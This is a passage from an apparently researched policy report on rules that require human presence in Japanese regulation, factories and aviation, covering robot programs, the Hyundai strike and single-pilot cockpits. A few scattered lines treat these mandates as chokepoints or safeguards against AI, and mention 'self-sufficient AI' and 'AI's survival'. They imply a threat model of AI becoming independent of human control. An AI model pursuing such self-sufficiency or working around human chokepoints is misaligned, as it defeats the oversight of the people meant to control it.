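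Public insurance sets fees for care by the standard cost of a service, so a provider that saves labor can expect lower fees. Junji Annen, the deputy chair, noted that this removed the incentive to adopt the technology. Kobayashi mentioned a proposal from the company Sompo Care to have one worker for every four residents instead of every three, and wanted providers to keep the savings.

Two trade associations of travel agents asked the Digital Agency in writing not to change the rule that each sales office must have its own certified manager. Takahashi of the Japan Tourism Agency argued on their behalf that local managers know the schools, fire brigades and bus companies they deal with, and can spot an unsafe trip. Takahashi cited a ski bus crash at Karuizawa, in which a travel agency had hired a cheap bus company and set an unreasonable schedule. Tatsuhiko Inadani, a law professor on the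 panel, said the issue in the crash seemed to be knowledge of the destination, which has little to do with where the sales office is.

The associations also had a commercial reason to like the rule. Most Japanese travel agencies are family businesses with a single office, so a ban on sharing managers between offices costs them nothing, while a rival with 50 branches must employ 50 managers. Online agencies are required to employ only one, yet they told the Tourism Agency that they employ dozens because the work demands it. Takahashi took this as proof that the managers matter, but it also suggests that companies would employ them without a mandate.

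### Accidents and savings

METI's February 2026 review links no accident to a relaxed staffing rule, but its statistics are unlikely to show such a link even if one exists. Reported accidents at solar plants rose after April 2021, when the ministry began to require reports from much smaller plants. They fell in fiscal 2023, after it stopped counting breakages that could be fixed by simply replacing parts. Solar capacity had also grown about sixfold in ten years. The figures end before the ministry allowed quarterly visits in 2025. A fair test would compare accident rates at sites with relaxed supervision with those at similar sites without it.

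The accident record has led Japan both to loosen and to tighten its rules. The state cut back its own approvals and inspections in the late 1990s because electric shocks and fires had become rarer, according to METI's *電気保安分野を巡る環境変化を見据えた中長期的な安全確保に向けて* (2026). When accidents rose again with the spread of renewable energy, the ministry extended its technical standards to small plants, even while it was loosening the rules on engineers. After a road collapsed into a broken sewer in Yashio, near Tokyo, in 2025, the Digital Agency treated the disaster as a reason to use more machines and produced detailed guidance on inspection technology for sewers.

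The savings are uncertain too. The Digital Agency commissioned the Mitsubishi Research Institute, a consulting firm, to estimate the economic effects, and lists the interim results in *Efforts to review analog regulations*. Any national estimate depends on how many employers use the technology that the law now permits. In 2025 officials admitted that practice was lagging well behind the law, and local surveyors, for instance, were still using tape measures.

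Individual cases show more clearly where savings come from. An electrical engineer who visits a site four times a year instead of twelve makes two-thirds fewer trips, although someone has to buy and monitor the sensors. Officials in the city of Machida tested X-rays and endoscopes on the pipes of three public buildings. They could see inside the pipes and replace only the damaged ones, which might save several hundred million yen, depending on the building. That saving comes from better information and would be worth having even if Japan had plenty of inspectors.

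### Labor shortage, cost or digitalization

The review began as a digitalization project. According to Silicon UK's *Japan’s Government Ends Use Of Floppy Disks*, the government had created the Digital Agency in 2021 after the pandemic exposed its reliance on paper files and old equipment. About two-fifths of the provisions that needed change concerned storage media, paper notices or trips to read documents, while only an eighth were on-site staffing rules.

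Employers' complaints, too, explain only some of the commission's choices. Business groups had asked for easier rules on care staff and travel managers. But the commission also took up a rule that requires a dedicated, qualified manager for each large septic tank, and Osawa acknowledged that no company had asked for that review. The commission was applying a general principle, so it could review a staffing rule even where nobody reported trouble filling the posts.

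The labor shortage was the main motive for changing the rules on chief electrical engineers. METI labels each of its recent changes a response to the shortage, and it began making them before the commission met. Low pay may contribute to the shortage in related work. About 70 percent of electrical contractors told the ministry they were short of electricians, yet the standard wage for electricians on public works ranks 41st among 51 trades. The ministry's 2024 plan called for better pay and conditions alongside the rule changes, but the ministry can amend its own regulations much faster than it can raise wages in private firms.

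Population decline has since become a more explicit reason for the whole program. In November 2025 the government placed its digital reform council under a new Population Strategy Headquarters and told it to keep services going as the population falls, according to the Digital Agency's *The Digital System Reform Review committee (9th meeting)* (2025). By then ministries had changed 98 percent of the provisions. The labor shortage strengthened the case for reform and helps explain why so few ministries resisted, but outside fields such as electrical safety it probably did not determine which rules changed.

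### A filter for new mandates

Japan has also made new rules of this kind harder to write. A 2023 law requires the government to ensure that regulations do not hinder the effective use of information technology, and the Digital Agency checks every government bill before it goes to parliament. In the main session of 2025, the agency examined 59 bills and found 140 provisions that might require a person to look at something or be present. It let four stand in full, all of which allow officials to enter premises where a suspect might hide or destroy evidence. Later that year, it found a bill that would have required a weather forecaster to be stationed at a fixed place, and it arranged for the work to be allowed online.

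The exception for evidence shows that a ministry can keep a requirement for human presence if it gives a specific reason. A legislator who wanted people in power plants as a safeguard against AI would need such a reason and would have to defend it to an agency whose job is to remove these requirements. Local governments are moving more slowly. In March 2026, about 34 percent had reviewed their ordinances or were doing so, up from 23 percent a year earlier.

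In July 2026 the government decided to turn the digital reform council into a council for AI and digital reform, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *デジタル行財政改革取りまとめ2026 概要* (2026). The council's new work includes a fundamental review of the laws and guidelines that affect AI development and use in Japan.

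## Factories: state robot programs in Japan, South Korea and China

Japan had to amend thousands of provisions before machines could take over inspection and on-site supervision. Its factories needed far fewer changes, because the law rarely requires a person to do production work such as welding a car body or packing a box. Exceptions include licensed boiler operators and handlers of hazardous chemicals. Factory safety law tends to keep people away from robots. Japanese employers, for example, must fence off a powerful industrial robot unless they can show that working beside it is safe. Anyone who wanted to require people at key steps in manufacturing would have to impose new rules on industries that governments are paying to automate.

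### Japan: 10 million robots by 2040

Japan's industry ministry (METI) revised its AI Robotics Strategy on June 30, 2026. The revised strategy keeps a target of about 10 million robots by 2040 and adds food service, food and drink manufacturing, and health care, for a total of 18 fields, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). Many of the other fields are also outside factories, including construction, elderly care, farming and security.

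Japanese factories installed 36,219 industrial robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a summary of annual data from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. To reach the target of 10 million by 2040, Japan would need to add about 700,000 robots a year, more than the roughly 600,000 that factories worldwide installed in 2025. Most of the 10 million would therefore have to be other kinds of robot, such as those that carry goods or patrol buildings.

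The ministry also chose Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank and other Japanese firms, and the national research institute AIST to build an AI model that robot makers can adapt to their own machines. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*, the project will receive ¥387.3 billion (about $2.4 billion) and could release its first model this fiscal year and improved versions every year after that. Asia Times puts the subsidy at about ¥1 trillion over five years. AFP's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* cites media reports that the full amount depends on results.

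The labor shortage is only one reason for this spending. METI's *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026), a summary of the strategy from April, lists three goals. The first is to make Japan a third power in robotics alongside the United States and China, with more than 30 percent of the world market and ¥20 trillion in sales by 2040. The second is to turn the labor shortage into demand for robots and put them to work in Japan early. The third covers economic growth, essential services and economic security.

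The ministry has reason to worry about foreign competition. Japanese companies sell about 70 percent of the world's industrial robots by value, but their share has been falling, and they had only about 12 percent of the larger market for service robots in 2022, according to METI's *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026). Because Japan is aging and short of workers, these companies have a home market in which to develop products for export.

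### South Korea: factories that run themselves

South Korea announced its Manufacturing AI 2030 strategy a day before Japan's revision. The government and private firms are to invest 20 trillion won (about $14 billion) by 2030. 뉴스토마토's *AI 입은 제조업…정부, 제조AI 20조 투자로 'AI 공장' 키운다* (2026) describes the strategy as a response to a shrinking workforce and tougher global competition. At the same event, the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, set a goal of raising South Korea's share of the humanoid robot market from about 1 percent to 20 percent. 손 (2026) reports in *김정관 “AI로봇 기업 30곳 육성…휴머노이드 시장 점유율 20% 목표* that Kim argued for moving quickly because China was already set up for mass production.

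The ministry wants 500 "AI factories" by 2030. People still work in these plants, but AI helps to plan production, check quality and maintain equipment. The ministry is also developing "full-stack AI factories", where AI would run the whole process without human intervention, according to Bizhankook. The ministry plans to test them from 2027 in ten industries, including cars, chips, steel and shipbuilding. The draft 2027 budget sets aside 120 billion won (about $87 million) for this research and for AI models specific to manufacturing.

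The results so far come from the more modest kind of factory. The ministry has supported 245 companies, and in 38 of the best projects productivity rose by 30.1 percent and defects fell by 15.5 percent, according to *산업부, 내년부터 10대 업종서 'AI 자율공장' 실증 추진* (황, 2026). Because these projects were selected for their success, the average gain across all projects was probably smaller. Factories also had trouble reusing one another's work and often had to develop the AI from scratch.

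South Korea's small firms lag behind its larger ones. Only about 1 percent of small and medium-sized manufacturers use AI that controls physical equipment, and the government plans to spend 5 trillion won to raise that share to 10 percent by 2030, according to 김 (2026), in *중기부, AI 도입 중소제조업체 1%에서 10%로 늘리기로*.

Shipbuilding is the clearest example of a labor shortage leading to automation. 안 (2026), in *[르포]도면 읽는 로봇·1500도 쇳물 앞 AI…M.AX, 韓 제조 지형 바꾸다*, saw six welding robots filling in for seven skilled workers at HD Hyundai Heavy Industries in Ulsan, with one person in the workshop. The robots run on rails, read the drawings and find the seams themselves.

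### The Hyundai Motor dispute

Hyundai Motor, also in Ulsan, has no trouble finding workers. When it advertised 400 production jobs in 2023, so many people applied that the recruitment website jammed. Its union opposes robots because members could lose good jobs to them.

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group presented the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and planned to deploy it in factories from 2028. Hyundai Motor's Korean union told its members that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without a labor-management agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan, sees threat to jobs* (2026). In June more than 86 percent of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to authorize a strike (The Korea Times, 2026). A partial walkout began on July 15. Yoo's *Hyundai Motor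 workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) describes it as the union's first strike against humanoids, although pay was also in dispute.

Hyundai and its union reached a tentative deal on August 25. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Hyundai agreed to keep the union informed about new technology, work with employees on adapting to it, and create 500 technical jobs on its Korean production lines over two years. Workers also won higher pay and bonuses. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds that the retirement age may rise to 65 if the law changes, and estimates that Hyundai lost about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales because of the strikes. The first article puts the lost sales at just over 1 trillion won.

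The reported terms don't reserve any task for a person, so the deal is not a human-operation mandate. The union gained information and new jobs, but apparently not the veto it had asserted in January. It also has little influence over where Hyundai deploys the robots first. The company is training Atlas at its US plant in Georgia and plans to use about 25,000 of the robots at Hyundai and Kia factories worldwide, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). Even under a binding Korean contract, Hyundai could develop the technology abroad and reopen negotiations once it worked.

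### China: "AI plus manufacturing" and the dark factories

China's program is the largest, and its official aims have the least to do with population. In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and seven other departments issued a plan for "AI plus manufacturing." By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose AI models in wide industrial use, 1,000 industrial AI agents, and 500 example applications for other factories to copy. They also want a secure domestic supply of the core technology. The current Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) directs AI research toward physical uses and treats robots as a main driver of economic growth, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

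Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024 and 59 percent of the world total. Electronics firms bought 96,400 of them and carmakers 78,900, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 percent of the robots.

The plants that attract the most attention are "dark factories," which can run with the lights off because nobody needs to work on the production line. The best-known is Xiaomi's smartphone plant in the Changping district of Beijing, designed to run around the clock and make about 10 million phones a year. Machines there place components on circuit boards, assemble and test the phones, and move parts between stations. Xiaomi says all the key processes are automatic. But engineers still set up the lines for new models and repair the machines, and the plant depends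 on suppliers that employ many people.

Phones suit this approach because a line makes millions of nearly identical small objects in a controlled space. Cars are harder to make this way. Robots do almost all the welding in a modern car plant, but people still do much of the final assembly, which involves fitting flexible parts such as cables and trim inside the body. A dark factory shows that machines can run a well-defined production process unattended for long periods. It is much weaker evidence that they could keep the factory going for years, as self-sufficient AI would require.

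### How much does population explain?

In 2025, robot installations were not growing fastest in the countries where the workforce was shrinking fastest, which suggests that a shrinking workforce is not the main reason countries buy robots. The table compares the IFR's figures with the United Nations projections given earlier.

| Country | Change in working-age population, 2025–2050 | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
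|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | −33% | 30,000 | −1% |
| Italy | −27% | 7,800 | −11% |
| Japan | −26% | 36,200 | −19% |
| China | −24% | 354,000 | +20% |
| Germany | −17% | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| United States | +4% | 38,500 | +12% |
| India | +13% | 10,500 | +15% |

Robot purchases in a single year are weak evidence about long-run causes, because they depend on when large industries build new plants. In China, for example, robot installations rose by 38 percent in the car industry but fell by 92 percent in textiles, according to *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026). The number of robots already in use fits the demographic explanation better. South Korea has 1,220 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, the highest density of any large economy, while Germany has 449 and Japan 446. This agrees with the studies that link aging to automation over several decades.

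China fits this pattern less well. It has roughly 2 million robots and about 120 million factory workers, a density of only 166 robots per 10,000 workers, according to IFR. The federation's earlier figure of 470 used a much smaller count of workers, so older rankings that place China ahead of Germany and Japan are misleading.

China also has high youth unemployment, with an urban rate of 18.9 percent in August 2025 for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students. Yet officials had predicted a shortage of nearly 30 million skilled workers in ten branches of manufacturing by 2025. These can both be true because many graduates do not want factory work at the pay and hours on offer, and others lack the skills. Industrial rivalry explains the timing of China's national robotics strategy better than population decline, which can't be the main reason because the working-age population was near its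 peak when the strategy began ten years ago. China wanted to move into more advanced manufacturing, and American restrictions on technology exports have since strengthened its case for self-reliance. Population decline will, however, make hiring harder in the coming decades.

The IFR expects labor shortages to support Chinese demand for robots, which it forecasts will grow by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029. However, the IFR represents robot makers, who benefit from the belief that demographic decline makes their products necessary.

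Europe has a similar demographic problem but a smaller state program. Neither Germany nor the EU has a robot target like Japan's, and the European Commission's 2025 Apply AI strategy offered about €1 billion across many industries. Robot installations in the EU fell by 11 percent in 2025. German works councils, which represent employees inside a company, have a legal right to be informed and consulted about new production technology. They can negotiate compensation for people who lose their jobs, but generally cannot stop the employer from replacing workers with machines.

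### What robots can do in 2026

Conventional industrial robots are fast and accurate when engineers program them for a narrow task. AI-controlled robots are more flexible but still limited to simple work, and METI lists their speed and precision as problems. The ministry expects them to patrol buildings and move objects before 2030. It expects them to do "finger work," such as assembling parts or handling irregularly shaped objects, around 2030 or later. Legged robots still have trouble walking steadily, even on simple ground.

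Hyundai's schedule is similar. Atlas was still in training and testing in September 2026, and Hyundai wants it to start with simpler logistics work and assemble parts by 2030. AI is improving quickly, so these dates could be too cautious, but the governments' largest targets depend on machines that do not yet do the work required.

### The cost of a new mandate

Subsidies make a human-operation mandate more expensive for employers. In the earlier example of a $50 worker and a $40 machine, a subsidy covering a quarter of the machine's price would lower it to $30, doubling the cost of the rule from $10 to $20. The government would be subsidizing machines that it also forbids firms to use fully.

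A mandate would also damage export plans. South Korea hopes to sell complete AI-run plants abroad by 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Hyundai Motor, and LG Join Forces... M.AX Alliance Officially Launched*, and it would be awkward to advertise plants that could not legally operate at home. Japan already has a narrower rule of this kind. Security robots that count as remotely operated vehicles must have a person controlling them from a distance, and METI lists this requirement as a regulatory problem because it limits the labor saved.

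A rule that reserved work for people would cost almost nothing today if it covered only work that machines cannot yet do, such as repairing equipment or connecting AI to it. In December 2026, South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said that even excellent AI models and data were of little use to a factory without people who could connect them to its machines (강, 2026, *'제조업 AI 경쟁력 확보'···김정관 산업부 장관, 지역 인재 육성 강조*).

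That may not last, because South Korea also plans to record what master craftsmen know before they retire and use it to train AI (Hong, 2026, *S. Korea to build national AI library from master craftsmen's know-how*). Timothy B. Lee had cited such unwritten knowledge as a reason to expect AI to need people for decades. Chip plants, which matter most to AI's survival, depend heavily on it. Boston Dynamics and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries plan to start testing Atlas for chip manufacturing in 2027, according to Newsway.

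## Aviation: the two-pilot cockpit and the staffed control tower

Factory owners rarely need a regulator's permission to replace a worker with a robot, but airlines need it to remove a pilot, and an airport with air traffic control cannot remove its controllers at will. Manufacturers have spent the past decade trying to loosen both requirements. Airliners must still have two pilots, but dozens of small airports in Europe have stopped keeping a controller in the tower or plan to do so.

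### The two-pilot rule

In the European Union, commercial flights must have two pilots at the controls if the aircraft is a jet or has more than nine passenger seats. At night or on instruments, a pilot may fly alone only in a turboprop with nine seats or fewer, according to *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation rules. American airlines must also have at least two pilots on every flight.

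For 40 years, an exemption from the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let one pilot fly business jets in the Cessna Citation 500 series, which includes about 1,250 aircraft, as Comoglio reported in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (2026). The FAA ended the exemption on September 29, 2026, so models certified for two pilots now require two, according to Htin (2026) in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*.

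The clearest argument for a second pilot is that the first may fall ill. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American records from 1980 to 1989. Pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on aircraft with a single pilot.

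Airlines have cut cockpit crews before. In the 1950s a crew typically consisted of two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment made the last three unnecessary. The American pilots' union fought to keep a third crew member until 1981, when a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets. The present two-pilot rule dates from that dispute.

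### One pilot during cruise, or one throughout

Manufacturers have proposed two forms of reduced-crew flight. In what regulators call extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots are in the cockpit for takeoff and landing, but during cruise one flies alone while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, the aircraft has only one pilot for the whole flight.

The first proposal saves labor on long flights, where airlines now carry extra pilots so that two can always be at the controls. American rules, for example, limit a crew of two to nine hours of flying, a crew of three to 13 and a crew of four to 17. If three pilots on a 12-hour overnight flight all work during the first and last hours, they have ten hours of cruise to divide among them.

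| | Three pilots, two at the controls | Two pilots, one at the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot-hours needed during cruise | 20 | 10 |
| Work per pilot during cruise | 6 h 40 min | 5 h |
| Rest per pilot during cruise | 3 h 20 min | 5 h |
| Pilots needed for one daily flight each way | about 33 | about 22 |

The last row is based on each pilot flying 800 hours a year, including time spent resting on board, against a European limit of 900. The airline needs a third fewer pilots on the route, and each appears to get more rest.

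That rest would be split into short periods, however. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), the main study of the idea, tested solo shifts of 150 minutes, so a ten-hour cruise would have four shifts and each pilot would rest twice. Each 150-minute rest also had to include time to wake up, recover from grogginess and be briefed. If recovery took 35 minutes, a pilot would have less than two hours to sleep at a time.

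Across a whole airline the savings would be small, because most flights are short and already have only two pilots. If a fifth of an airline's pilots fly three-pilot routes, cutting their number by a third reduces the total by about 7 percent. Even that saving also depends on changing the limits on working hours. Rutten and colleagues assumed that Europe would keep its present limits, under which a crew of two could not take over the longest flights, so they expected no economic benefit. Airlines would then pay for new equipment and training and still need the third pilot.

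Single-pilot operations would save far more, since they would halve the crew on ordinary short flights. They would also require a far more capable aircraft. A lone pilot could collapse during takeoff or landing, when a delay of seconds can be fatal. The aircraft would have to detect this at once, then abandon the takeoff or choose an airport and land there by itself. Rutten and colleagues point out in the companion report that the aircraft must therefore be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions when something unforeseen happened.

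An airliner safe enough to fly with one pilot could, in most conditions, fly with none. If the pilot remained a human chokepoint, it would be because the law required one, not because the aircraft depended on one.

Designers have considered putting the second pilot on the ground. If one person on the ground supported each flight from start to finish, the airline would save no labor. If one person supported several flights, they might have to take over in an unfamiliar emergency after hours of boredom. An attacker could also jam the radio link they would rely on.

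### What the EASA study tested

EASA commissioned the study in 2022 to find out whether cruising with one pilot could be as safe as flying with two throughout. A group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace center, did the work with its German counterpart DLR and the consultancy Deep Blue. The researchers reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They used an Airbus A320 simulator in one to study sleep, fatigue and boredom, and an A350 simulator in the other to see how a lone pilot coped with normal flight and with failures.

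They then went through what can go wrong in cruise, from fire to hijacking, and asked what the second pilot contributes in each case. Four problems came up repeatedly.

**Incapacitation.** In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No device that the researchers found could match a human colleague, who notices sweating, closing eyes or strange inputs and can ask what is wrong. A system that detects odd control inputs doesn't help much in cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long periods. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that is slower than having a second pilot, and cargo flights have no cabin crew. Sudden, complete incapacitation is rare, but partial forms are much more common. In the survey, pilots reported noticing partial incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours.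 That figure is only a rough guide because it includes severe tiredness and relies on memory.

In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They also reported being bored throughout, with nobody to talk to.

Earlier studies suggest that **grogginess after waking**, which researchers call sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. A pilot who has just woken should therefore not take the controls or join in decisions immediately. In the simulator, most crews had trouble following that procedure when something had gone wrong, especially if the captain was the one waking up. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person stays usefully conscious for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

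Two pilots constantly check each other's decisions, and a pilot flying alone loses that check. In the A350 experiment, one pilot who was alone during a medical emergency in the cabin chose an unsuitable airport to divert to. The mistake came to light only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no general replacement for the second pilot's judgment.

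A lone pilot also can't leave the seat to use the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits, about as long as a solo shift.

Some results favored one-pilot cruise. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted solo segment, and the experiment found no measurable effect of sleep inertia on performance. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Lone pilots also rated their workload as comfortable in normal cruise. European rules already let one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, so one-pilot cruise would extend an existing practice, though under the current rules the napping pilot is within arm's reach of the other.

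Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated," which is a weaker claim than that one-pilot cruise is dangerous. Manufacturers had told the researchers what their new cockpits were meant to do but not how, so the researchers could not judge whether the equipment would work. EASA's summary likewise limits the conclusion to the current cockpit design. A manufacturer with a reliable way to detect pilot incapacitation could reopen the question.

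Both sides of the public debate have cited accidents that are weaker evidence than they seem. Opponents cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors failed in cruise. The captain, who had been resting, returned within 90 seconds but could not save the aircraft. The accident shows how quickly an emergency can develop in cruise, but two pilots were already at the controls. The landing on the Hudson River the same year shows two pilots working well together, but it happened just after takeoff, when the modest proposal would still require both. The Germanwings crash of 2015 is harder for supporters to answer. A copilot alone in the cockpit locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. EASA had planned to require mental health screening for pilots who would fly alone.

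### EASA and Airbus since the study

EASA had already slowed its move toward smaller crews. In February 2023 it ruled out flights with a single pilot throughout before 2030, but thought flights might operate with one pilot at the controls during cruise from 2027, according to Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030*. In January 2025 it postponed its decision on cruise to 2030, as Goytia reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). It also changed the purpose of its rulemaking from preparing for smaller crews to promoting "smart cockpit" equipment for crews of two. It would consider smaller crews only after that equipment had proved its value in normal service.

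The study's publication in June 2025 confirmed this approach. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists even the smart cockpit rules as on hold.

Airbus had hoped to certify the A350 for one-pilot cruise and start using it on Cathay Pacific passenger flights in 2025, but no airline has started. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expects projects such as Dragonfly, Airbus's system for automatic diversion and landing, to stay at the research stage for some years because regulators are not supporting them. The equipment could still appear in cockpits as an aid to two pilots, which would give Airbus the operating data it needs to ask regulators again to approve one-pilot cruise.

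Politics played a part alongside safety. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, calls the topic "very sensitive" and notes growing attention from unions. EASA asked the researchers to stop updating their website in 2023 and kept them away from public conferences. But pilots' associations took part in the project's consultation group, along with airlines and manufacturers.

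### Did a pilot shortage drive the proposal?

Airbus and Dassault, a French maker of business jets, applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. For much of that time airlines had too many pilots. When the Cathay project became public in June 2021, the pandemic had grounded fleets and airlines had laid off many pilots. Arab News' *Cathay working with Airbus on single-pilot system for long-haul flights* (2021) mentions savings on pay and hotels but not a pilot shortage. Filippo Tomasello, a former EASA official, predicted that the pandemic would speed up the change because airlines were so short of money.

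Crew shortages became part of the case for single-pilot flight once travel recovered. Whitley, in *Airlines want you to get comfortable with flying without a co-pilot* (November 2022), gave both lower costs and crew shortages as motives, and reported that more than 40 countries had asked ICAO, the UN's aviation body, to help make single-pilot flight safe. By February 2023 the industry was presenting single-pilot flight as a way to ease a labor shortage. Airbus itself has emphasized a better balance of work and rest for crews.

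Manufacturers pursued the same project both when pilots were plentiful and when they were scarce, so cost explains it better than the shortage does. The shortage gave them a more acceptable reason to offer. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Safety Starts With 2* calls the proposal "cost-cutting sold as innovation", and the chronology supports that view of the motive.

The industry disagrees about whether there is a pilot shortage. Boeing forecast in 2025 that the world's airlines would need about 660,000 new pilots over the next 20 years. Many of those pilots would replace people who retire, so the forecast doesn't show that airlines will run short. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman did forecast a shortage of about 80,000 pilots worldwide by 2032. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, denies that the United States has a shortage and points out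 that the FAA has licensed more airline pilots than the airlines have hired. Boeing and the union both have a stake in the question, because Boeing sells aircraft and training and the union wants to protect its members' jobs and pay.

American hiring since the pandemic mostly supports the union. Small regional airlines did cancel flights in 2022 because they could not replace pilots who left for larger carriers. Several then raised starting pay to about $90 an hour, close to double the old rate, and applicants returned. Large American airlines hired about 13,000 pilots in 2022 but fewer than half as many in 2024, partly because Boeing was delivering aircraft late. The shortage was expensive for the airlines, but it was not demographic, because higher pay largely ended it within two years.

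The demographic case is stronger in Japan. Its airlines hired heavily during the boom of the late 1980s and early 1990s, and those pilots will reach retirement age around 2030. The transport ministry has warned for years of a "2030 problem," in which airlines will have to recruit several hundred pilots a year while the number of young adults falls. The immediate cause is the earlier surge in hiring, but a shrinking population makes the retirees harder to replace.

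Japan has responded by increasing the supply of qualified pilots, much as extra exam dates do for electrical engineers, and has left the two-pilot rule intact. In 2015 it raised the age limit for airline pilots to 67, although the international limit for flights abroad is still 65. It later increased the yearly intake of its state flying college from 72 to 108.

### Air traffic controllers

The shortage of controllers is much easier to establish, because one agency in each country usually employs most of them and sets a staffing target. In 2025 the FAA had about 10,800 fully certified controllers, roughly a quarter fewer than the target of about 14,600 set by a working group of the agency and the controllers' union. Including trainees, the FAA employed roughly 13,200, about 6 percent fewer than ten years earlier, while traffic had grown by about 10 percent.

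Few people can fill air traffic controller posts quickly. Applicants must be US citizens under 31, and controllers must retire at 56 unless they receive a waiver. Training starts with several months at the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City, where about a third of students fail. Those who pass usually need another two or three years of supervised work, and some fail at that stage too. If a fifth of them drop out then, about 54 of every 100 people who enter the academy become certified. To gain 1,000 controllers, the FAA would have to admit about 1,850 people and wait several years, while other controllers retire.

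The FAA is short of controllers because it hired too few, not because of demographic decline. Thousands of people apply whenever it opens a hiring round, but between 2013 and 2023 it hired only about two-thirds of the controllers it needed according to its own staffing models. Budget disputes and the pandemic also interrupted training. The FAA has since raised trainees' pay, offered bonuses to controllers who delay retirement, and let some colleges teach its academy's course. It planned to hire at least 8,900 controllers from 2025 to 2028.

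In the meantime the United States has mostly accepted delays and fewer flights when controller posts are empty. When too few controllers are on duty, the FAA spaces aircraft farther apart or holds them on the ground. During the government shutdown of late 2025, controllers worked without pay and more of them stayed home. The FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 large airports, first by 4 percent and then by 6 percent, rather than let software take over the vacant positions.

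Europe has similar trouble. IATA, the airlines' trade association, calculated that delays due to air traffic control more than doubled between 2015 and 2024, although flights increased by only about 7 percent. It blamed most of the delays on shortages of staff and capacity, and attributed more than half to France and Germany. Airlines have an interest in blaming controllers, and "capacity" can also mean old equipment or badly divided airspace. But Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that manages Europe's traffic flows, also lists staffing among the main causes. Several countries cut recruitment during the pandemic, and training replacements takes years.

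### Remote towers

A tower controller decides when aircraft may land, take off or cross a runway, and needs to see that the runway is clear. In a remote tower, cameras on a mast at the airport film the runway and the sky around it. A data link carries the pictures to a center that may be hundreds of kilometers away, where screens show the controller the same view as the tower windows. The controller can zoom in, switch to infrared at night, and see labels on moving aircraft. Microphones pick up engine noise, and the controller still talks to pilots by radio.

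Sweden opened the first remote tower in 2015, when controllers in Sundsvall took over air traffic control for the airport at Örnsköldsvik, more than 100 kilometers away. The same center later added Sundsvall's own airport, Linköping and a new airport in the Scandinavian mountains, which opened in 2019 without a conventional tower. Norway's state airport company, Avinor, began in 2019 with the island of Røst and built a center in Bodø for an initial group of 15 small airports. Many of these airports had never had full controllers. Their staff give pilots information about traffic and weather but do not issue clearances.

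A remote tower center saves labor in two ways. Its staff can cover for one another's breaks and sick days, which is hard at an isolated airport with three or four employees. One person can also serve several airports with few flights. Suppose each of 15 airports needs one person on duty for 16 hours a day. If filling a post around the clock takes about five workers, each airport needs a little over three, or about 50 in all. If one person could watch three airports at once, the center would need about 17. European researchers have tested that arrangement successfully, but regulators approve it case by case, and aircraft at different airports may need attention at the same time. Larger airports save less. London City has had a remote tower since 2021, and its controllers still serve only that airport.

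International rules require controllers to keep a continuous visual watch on the airport. When remote towers appeared, ICAO kept that requirement but amended its procedures so that controllers can meet it through an approved camera system. As with Japan's electrical engineers, the rules still require a qualified human, who can now work remotely.

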